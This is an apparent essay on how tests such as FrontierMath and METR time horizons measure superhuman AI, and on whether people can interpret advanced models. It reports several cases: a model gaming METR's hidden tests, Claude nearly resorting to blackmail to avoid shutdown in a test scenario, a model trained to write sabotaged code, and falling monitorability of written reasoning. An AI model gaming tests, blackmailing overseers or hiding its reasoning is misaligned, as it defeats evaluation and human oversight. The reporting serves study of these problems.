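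Mistakes in the answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 20 of them, and a system gets 10 others wrong. The system disagrees with the key 30 times, and the key is wrong in two-thirds of those cases. The examiner can still find such mistakes, as Epoch did, because a mathematician who has overlooked a mistake can often recognise it when somebody points it out.

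A test like this can also measure ability beyond that of any one examiner. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the problems cover most branches of mathematics, so probably no single person could solve nearly all of Tier 4 in a reasonable time. But somebody still has to be able to solve each problem, or the answer key would be incomplete.

### Tasks timed by people

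METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. For each AI system it then fits a curve like the one above, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50 per cent chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

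To measure a system accurately, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks it can do. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 were eight hours or longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, solved some of the hardest. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The results had also become more sensitive to the method of analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less.

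In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reported METR's estimate as at least 16 hours. This result shows that the model is good at the tasks METR tested, but not how good.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, because it cheated. In some tasks it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another it dug out hidden code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) got very different results depending on how it treated these attempts:

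| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 2,000 hours a year, 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may penalise a system that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success rewards a system for something the test wasn't meant to measure. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

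METR uses AI models and keyword searches to look for cheating, and people then review the suspicious attempts. A system that cheated more cleverly might have its cheating counted as success, so a high score could reflect METR's failure to detect cheating as well as the system's ability.

Even without cheating, the time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a machine. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If human time determined difficulty, GPT-5 should have had a roughly even chance on every task that takes a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Instead, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that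 take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The type of task matters even more. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

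On 20 November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

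Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable AIs, but timing people on them is expensive. A 2,000-hour task would occupy one specialist for a year, and METR would want several specialists in case some were unusually slow or gave up. It could ask experts to estimate the time instead, as it already does for some tasks, but nobody can easily check an estimate for work that no one has done. If nobody can complete a task, there are no completion times to average.

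### Problems that nobody has solved

Examiners can set problems that nobody has solved if a program can check the answers. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Epoch AI made them into a test. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a system must prove or disprove it. The system gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A program then checks the proof, so the examiners only have to make sure that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

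In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The test was too hard to separate those four from each other. Epoch gave Astra further attempts, some with a larger budget, and it solved five problems at least once. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, but proved another in only one of three. All these attempts together cost more than $220,000.

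Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. This total can't be compared directly with the two Astra solved, because the other solvers didn't have to keep to Epoch's limits. The published solutions may also enter the training data of later models, so examiners will have to leave out those problems when testing those models.

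When a company announces a result such as the Navier–Stokes proof, readers can't work out how often the same system fails. Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Epoch reports both for a fixed list of problems, so readers can work out the failure rate on that list.

The scores may still understate mathematical ability, because a system can find a proof and then run out of money translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, its argument was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra work was deriving a known result that Lean's library lacked.

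It is also hard to judge how difficult an unsolved problem is. Bloom could estimate this from how much attention specialists had given the problem, but he and Adamczewski warn that a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone has missed. When a system solves such a problem, mathematicians will therefore have a clearer idea of how large its advantage over people is once they have studied the solution. Examiners can still rank two systems that solve problems no person had solved by counting how many each solves within the same limits.

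### Questions that events will answer

Few questions outside mathematics have answers that Lean can check, but events eventually settle some of them. In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for future events, such as a central bank raising interest rates by June. Organisers often grade these forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

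The organiser of a forecasting tournament doesn't need to be a good forecaster, so a tournament could rank two systems that both predict events better than any person. In *ForecastBench* (2024), Ezra Karger and colleagues found that expert human forecasters beat the best language model they tested, but models have improved a lot since then.

Such rankings require many questions because luck affects the scores. Suppose one system forecasts 70 per cent for events that have a 70 per cent chance, while another forecasts 60 per cent. Their expected average scores are 0.21 and 0.22, where lower is better. They would need to answer about 340 unrelated questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a result as more than luck. No forecaster, however intelligent, could expect to score better than 0.21 on these questions without information that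 changed the odds.

Organisers also can't score a forecast about the effects of an action that people decide not to take. If a system predicts that releasing a new microbe would kill wild grasses, and people therefore keep the microbe in the laboratory, they will never learn whether the forecast was right. Questions about the distant future are nearly as hard to use in a test, because people may have to decide whether to trust a system long before they learn the answers.

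### When only an expert can judge

Some work has no answer key, and no program or later event can show whether it is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

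The authors were well placed to judge because they had already worked on the questions, and the agents couldn't have copied the answers because nobody had published them. But two papers are a small sample, and an author may favour her own approach. Her rejection is strong evidence if she can point to a mistake others can check, but not as strong if she says only that the work isn't interesting, because weaker judges sometimes fail to recognise better work.

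In a similar exercise in its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI has helped people find mistakes in FrontierMath, but in METR's trial it couldn't replace them in writing new tests.

Examiners can hide who produced an answer so that judges don't mark it down for coming from a machine. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published. Thirty referees assessed 39 answers from four AI systems without knowing where each came from, and answers to seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees could consider how original and well written a proof was, which Lean can't do. But each new system means more work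 for the referees, and hiding the author doesn't help a referee who can't follow the argument.

### Ranking systems against each other

No single test covers the whole range from weak systems to strong ones, but examiners can put several tests on one scale if some systems take more than one of them. Suppose an older system scores 50 per cent on an easy test and 12 per cent on a hard one. If we set the difficulty of the easy test at 0, the formula gives the system an ability of 0 and the hard test a difficulty of 2, because 1/(1 + e²) is 0.12. A newer system scores 88 per cent on the hard test, so its ability is 4. If it then scores 50 per cent on a third test, that test also has a difficulty of 4, and a system that scores 88 per cent on it has an ability of 6.

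None of these steps uses a human score, so the scale can continue past the best people, as chess ratings do, as long as examiners keep finding harder questions whose answers they can check. If every system scored 100 per cent on every test, the index would reach a ceiling too.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. But Epoch's index for software put Fable ahead of Astra by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. The overall ranking might therefore mislead a company choosing a system to write programs.

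The index also can't measure how far a system is above people unless people take the same tests, and it can only include abilities that somebody has tested. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much less ability than such tests suggest. METR has likewise found that AI systems do considerably worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

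People already use the index to draw important conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi discusses a METR study from November 2026, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 3 times. Comparing rates this way assumes that a ten-point rise means the same at the top of the scale as lower down. In the item-response formula, a given rise in ability multiplies the odds of success on any given question by the same amount, wherever the rise starts. But a rise from 150 to 160 might let a system do many more useful things, while one from 160 to 170 might mostly help it with problems that few people need solved, or the other way round.

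## Whether people could understand how an advanced AI works

A test can show how well an AI performs without showing how it works. Suppose a bank's AI has been right about 95 per cent of past borrowers, and it now rejects Maria's loan application. Its answer is the rejection. Its reasons are whatever counted against her, such as two missed payments. Its mechanism is the calculation that led from her application to the rejection. The bank could understand the answer without knowing the reasons or the mechanism.

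Two accounts of a machine can match its answers equally well even if only one describes its mechanism. Suppose a machine gives the sum of all the whole numbers from 1 to any number you enter, so entering 100 gives 5,050. It might add the numbers one at a time, or it might multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the machine, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the steps inside. Both accounts of this machine are behaviourally faithful, but at most one is explanatorily faithful.

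Mechanistic interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks, and they want explanations that match the steps a network actually takes. They can read every number in a network exactly, change any of them and run it again, which no brain scientist can do with a brain. But having all the numbers isn't enough to understand the network. Someone who worked through its billions of multiplications by hand might understand no more than a child who follows the steps of long division without knowing why they work.

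### Too long to follow or too short to be true

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people will never understand some of the decisions of a superintelligent AI. He reasons that a complete explanation of such a decision would be too much for a person to take in, while one short enough to follow would leave out things that mattered.

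His example is a mortgage application that an AI judges on a hundred facts. It could report all hundred and the weight it gave to each, which would be no use to the applicant, or it could mention the one or two most important. To see how the short version can go wrong, suppose the AI approves anyone whose total is above zero. Maria's salary adds 3 points, her savings add 2, and each of the other 98 facts takes off 0.06:

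3 + 2 − (98 × 0.06) = −0.88.

The AI turns her down, although anyone who heard only about her salary and savings would expect it to say yes.

A short explanation may still work. If most of the 98 facts are signs that Maria pays her bills late, the bank can say so in one sentence. But if the facts have nothing in common, no such sentence exists. A neural network also does more than add up the effects of separate facts. The effect of one fact can depend on another, and a hundred facts make 4,950 pairs to consider.

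Yampolskiy supports his view with the result that no compression method can give every string of a given length its own shorter code. There are eight strings of three bits, for example, but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. He infers that some of an AI's decisions will have no explanation shorter than the whole calculation.

This shows that some possible strings can't be shortened, but not that an AI's decisions are among them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network can handle new cases only because its training data contain regularities. If researchers scramble the data, the network may memorise them but learns nothing it can use on new cases. So a network that is good at judging new borrowers must have learned some patterns, and those patterns make a shorter description of its decisions possible, though that description might still be too long for anyone to read.

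Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard by requiring explanations to be 100 per cent accurate. Engineers can explain why a bridge collapsed without giving the position of every atom in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Guaranteeing that an AI will never do a certain thing requires more precision than knowing roughly what it is doing.

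One of Yampolskiy's own examples counts against his conclusion that no explanation, except a trivial one, can be both accurate and understandable. He imagines a chess program whose explanation for giving up its queen is that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Anyone who knows the rules can follow the whole explanation if the opponent has only one legal reply each time, but with three replies each time there are 3^11, or 177,147, lines to check. So an accurate explanation can be easy to follow, although some are hopeless. Even the easy one gives only the reason for the sacrifice, not how the program found it.

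Yampolskiy's two other arguments are weaker. The first is that a human mind has a limited number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind that has more. But a mileage counter with 30 wheels has 10^30 states, and a child can understand it because all the wheels work in the same way. In the second, he compares explanations to mathematical proofs and notes Gödel's result that some true statements have no proof. That may limit what an AI can prove about numbers, but it doesn't make the AI's own calculation inexplicable, because the record of a program's steps proves that it gave the output it did.

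Yampolskiy accepts that people and superintelligent machines may be the same class of computer "given infinite time", which is close to what Deutsch says. But people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and he thinks a machine able to hold a trillion would be beyond our understanding for all practical purposes.

### Whether we are like small children

Yampolskiy writes that a superintelligence would probably have more trouble explaining some of its decisions to the cleverest human than a scientist would have explaining quantum physics to a severely disadvantaged four-year-old. He doesn't measure the gap in ability in either case, so the comparison illustrates his view but adds little evidence for it.

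A four-year-old can't follow quantum physics, but some four-year-olds grow up to be physicists. If people trying to understand an advanced AI are in a similar position, they may just need sixteen years of lessons. An AI that could explain its decisions to people who had taken such a course would not be incomprehensible, but the course would take too long to help with urgent decisions.

This reply is incomplete, because a child's brain matures as she learns. An adult can go on learning, but she can't expect her brain to develop again as it did between the ages of four and twenty. If the physicist needed both the lessons and the brain development, lessons alone might not be enough for us.

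Adults can use tools to do some of what a better brain would do. Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, compare Alice, who understands physics with the help of a memory aid in her head, with David, who keeps the same aid in a notebook. They see no reason to deny that David with his notebook understands physics. They also describe Bob, who can't explain or recognise safe driving but has an excellent record because he obeys the prompts of a safety system in his car.

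Both men do well with their tools, but only David could explain what he is doing. Software for studying an AI might also help an engineer with or without giving her that understanding. She is like David if it draws her a diagram from which she can work out what the AI will do next. If it lights up green when the AI is safe, she has to trust whoever built the light, and she is like Bob.

A simplified explanation can also be worth having. Yampolskiy says that a five-year-old who asks where babies come from may hear that a seed from daddy and an egg from mummy join together in mummy's tummy, while a younger child may hear that a stork brings them. He treats both as fallbacks for when a full explanation is impossible. But only the first explanation lets a child work out that a baby might look like its father. It leaves out nearly everything a biologist knows, but it is still part of the true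 explanation. People might understand an advanced AI in the same partial way, and the value of that understanding would depend on how much of it was correct.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong version holds that people can understand everything that matters for how an AI behaves, and its weak version that they can understand most of it. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and tools to help them think. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing for either version. They say interpretability researchers already rely on it, because their research would be hopeless if even the weak version were false.

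Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate this with two overlapping circles. One contains the concepts a machine uses and the other contains the concepts people understand. "Spider", for example, would be in the overlap. The rest of the machine's circle contains concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these from a good teacher, as the grandmasters seem to have done with a few of AlphaZero's. The others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, affect what the machine does, but nobody could ever explain them to a human, so people would be cognitively closed to them.

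The number of alien concepts a machine has matters less than what it uses them for. A medical AI might have a thousand that affect only how it arranges its notes, and doctors could ignore those, but a single one that affected drug doses would be far more worrying.

The strong version depends on something very like Deutsch's thesis that people can explain anything that can be explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this connection themselves, and describe their principle as a kind of explanatory universality, modelled on the universality of computers. If Deutsch is right, people can understand any explanation a machine uses, but if he is wrong, some future machine might rely on an explanation that people can't grasp.

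The strong version covers only AIs within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define, so it is unclear exactly how much it claims. The principle would be true by definition if the class contained only AIs that people can understand, but it would depend on the whole of Deutsch's thesis if the class contained every possible AI. Even that thesis might not be enough, because parts of a network may hold no explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or use a jumble of unreliable rules of thumb. If a network had memorised a list of ten million exceptions, people could understand what the list was for and still be unable to say what was on it.

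The weak version doesn't depend on Deutsch's argument. People might have permanent limits and still understand most of what an AI does, because it learned from human writing about a world we also live in. But the part they don't understand could be the part we care about. People might also understand each copy of an AI on its own and still be surprised by what 10,000 copies do together, just as someone who has studied a single starling may not expect what a flock does.

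### Reading unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a paper from Anthropic, provides the most detailed evidence so far about which of a model's internal states people can read. The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside Claude that the model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so.

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns long lists of numbers into new ones. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the numbers at one layer would alter the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to separate a pattern's general meaning from its effect in a particular sentence. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

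Suppose a layer had only two numbers. On average, raising the first by 1 adds 3 points to the score for "spider" and 1 point to the score for "ant", while raising the second by 1 adds 1 point to "spider" and 2 to "ant". If the numbers are currently 2 and 1, the scores are

spider: (2 × 3) + (1 × 1) = 7

ant: (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 4,

so the lens lists "spider" first. The real lists are far longer, and the lens ranks every word in the vocabulary.

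When Claude read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This is good evidence that the "spider" pattern helped produce the answer, because changing a by-product would not have affected it. On 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, swapping that step produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in two of the models and 54 per cent in a smaller one.

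The readable patterns made up only a small part of the activity. About 25 words were active at once, and together they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal numbers. Their share of the work was much larger in some tasks than in others. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

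| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Claude says French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Claude still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Claude still notices a French sentence |

Something else in the network, which the lens doesn't show, must keep track of the language when Claude writes. When the researchers suppressed the most active readable patterns throughout a text, Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions and tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but its score on questions that required several steps fell almost to zero. So the lens seems to reveal a good deal about Claude's deliberate reasoning and much less about the rest of its processing.

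It can also reveal reasons that a model doesn't give. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude didn't blackmail him, but the lens listed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude had written anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. It seems to have held back partly because it thought the scenario was fake, which its behaviour alone wouldn't have shown.

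Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the lens's limits. It can show only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a kind of trick instruction, comes out as two words. It produces a list that doesn't show how the items are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and they don't know whether these lists are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something real that they have failed to recognise.

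These limits matter for explanatory optimism. The lens describes everything in words people already use, so it could never show an alien concept as such. If Claude had one, the lens would list a few loosely related words or nonsense, or the concept might lie in the nine-tenths of the activity that the lens doesn't capture. The experiments show that people can read part of what Claude does, but they can't show how much of the rest is alien.

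### What present models leave open

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it looks like an easier way to learn their reasons, though how much it reveals varies between models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was much less informative to monitors than that of the company's earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

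This makes such models harder to supervise, but it is weak evidence that people couldn't understand their thoughts. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to Astra and attributed the decline partly to their design, their training and the wish to save computing time, and partly to their greater ability. A student who has learned to do algebra in her head also writes down fewer steps, but her teacher could still follow the missing ones if she wrote them out.

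Success on today's models is also weak evidence about future ones, because designs change. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass text through some of the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they expected other companies to take the technique further than Astra does, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning steps at all. Future models may also learn less from human writing and more from trial and error, which would make them less likely to share our concepts.

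Failing to understand parts of today's models doesn't show that people couldn't understand an advanced AI either. Before the Jacobian lens, researchers often used a simpler lens that treated the numbers in every layer as if they were already in the form used by the last layer. It gave nonsense for many of the earlier layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for the changes between layers, and it finds sensible words in some of the places where the older lens found none. People could read those parts of the network once they had a better tool, and the same may be true of much that they can't read now.

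### How to measure understanding

People can easily be wrong about whether they understand a model. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone who can't tell English from French, watches Claude handle French, and concludes that it understands English. A safer test would be whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do.

The explanation would have to be short enough for a person to read. A book of 100,000 words is a reasonable limit, since it would take about 14 hours to read at 10 bits per second. As in the test suggested for the Navier–Stokes proof, people who had studied the book and people who hadn't would both make predictions, here about the model's behaviour in situations the book doesn't mention. The book's score would be the share of the possible improvement it produced, calculated like the share of the performance gap in OpenAI's experiments with weaker teachers. If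 people are right 60 per cent of the time without the book and 81 per cent with it, and the best possible figure is 95 per cent, the share is 21/35, or 0.6. The best possible figure may be below 100 per cent because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

Vinge's principle implies that no book could teach people to predict every move of a superhuman chess program, so the questions shouldn't all be about the model's exact answers. A reader who couldn't have found a sacrifice might still predict that the program wouldn't play it if a particular pawn were missing. She might also predict whether a model will refuse a request, or which fact in a loan application would change its decision.

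Some of the questions should be about changes to the network itself, like the swap of "spider" for "ant". People could learn a model's habits from long familiarity, as the nurse did with her consultant, but they are much less likely to predict the result of a change they have never seen unless they know something about the mechanism.

Researchers could then repeat the test with books of different lengths and with newer models. If the share kept rising as the books got longer, the main obstacle would be reading time. If it stopped at 0.6 for people, while another AI that read the same books reached 0.9, the books would contain something that people couldn't use, and researchers could look there for alien concepts. If the share fell with each new generation of models, even as methods of explanation improved, weak explanatory optimism would begin to look doubtful.

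A book about a model could score highly and still miss something serious. If the model sabotages one program in a thousand, a book that describes it as completely honest will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Examiners would therefore need to score rare and dangerous behaviour separately. Anthropic has tried the lens on a model it had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Given an ordinary programming request, the model could write code that looked normal, but the lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as it began to reply, which would give a reader reason to check the code.
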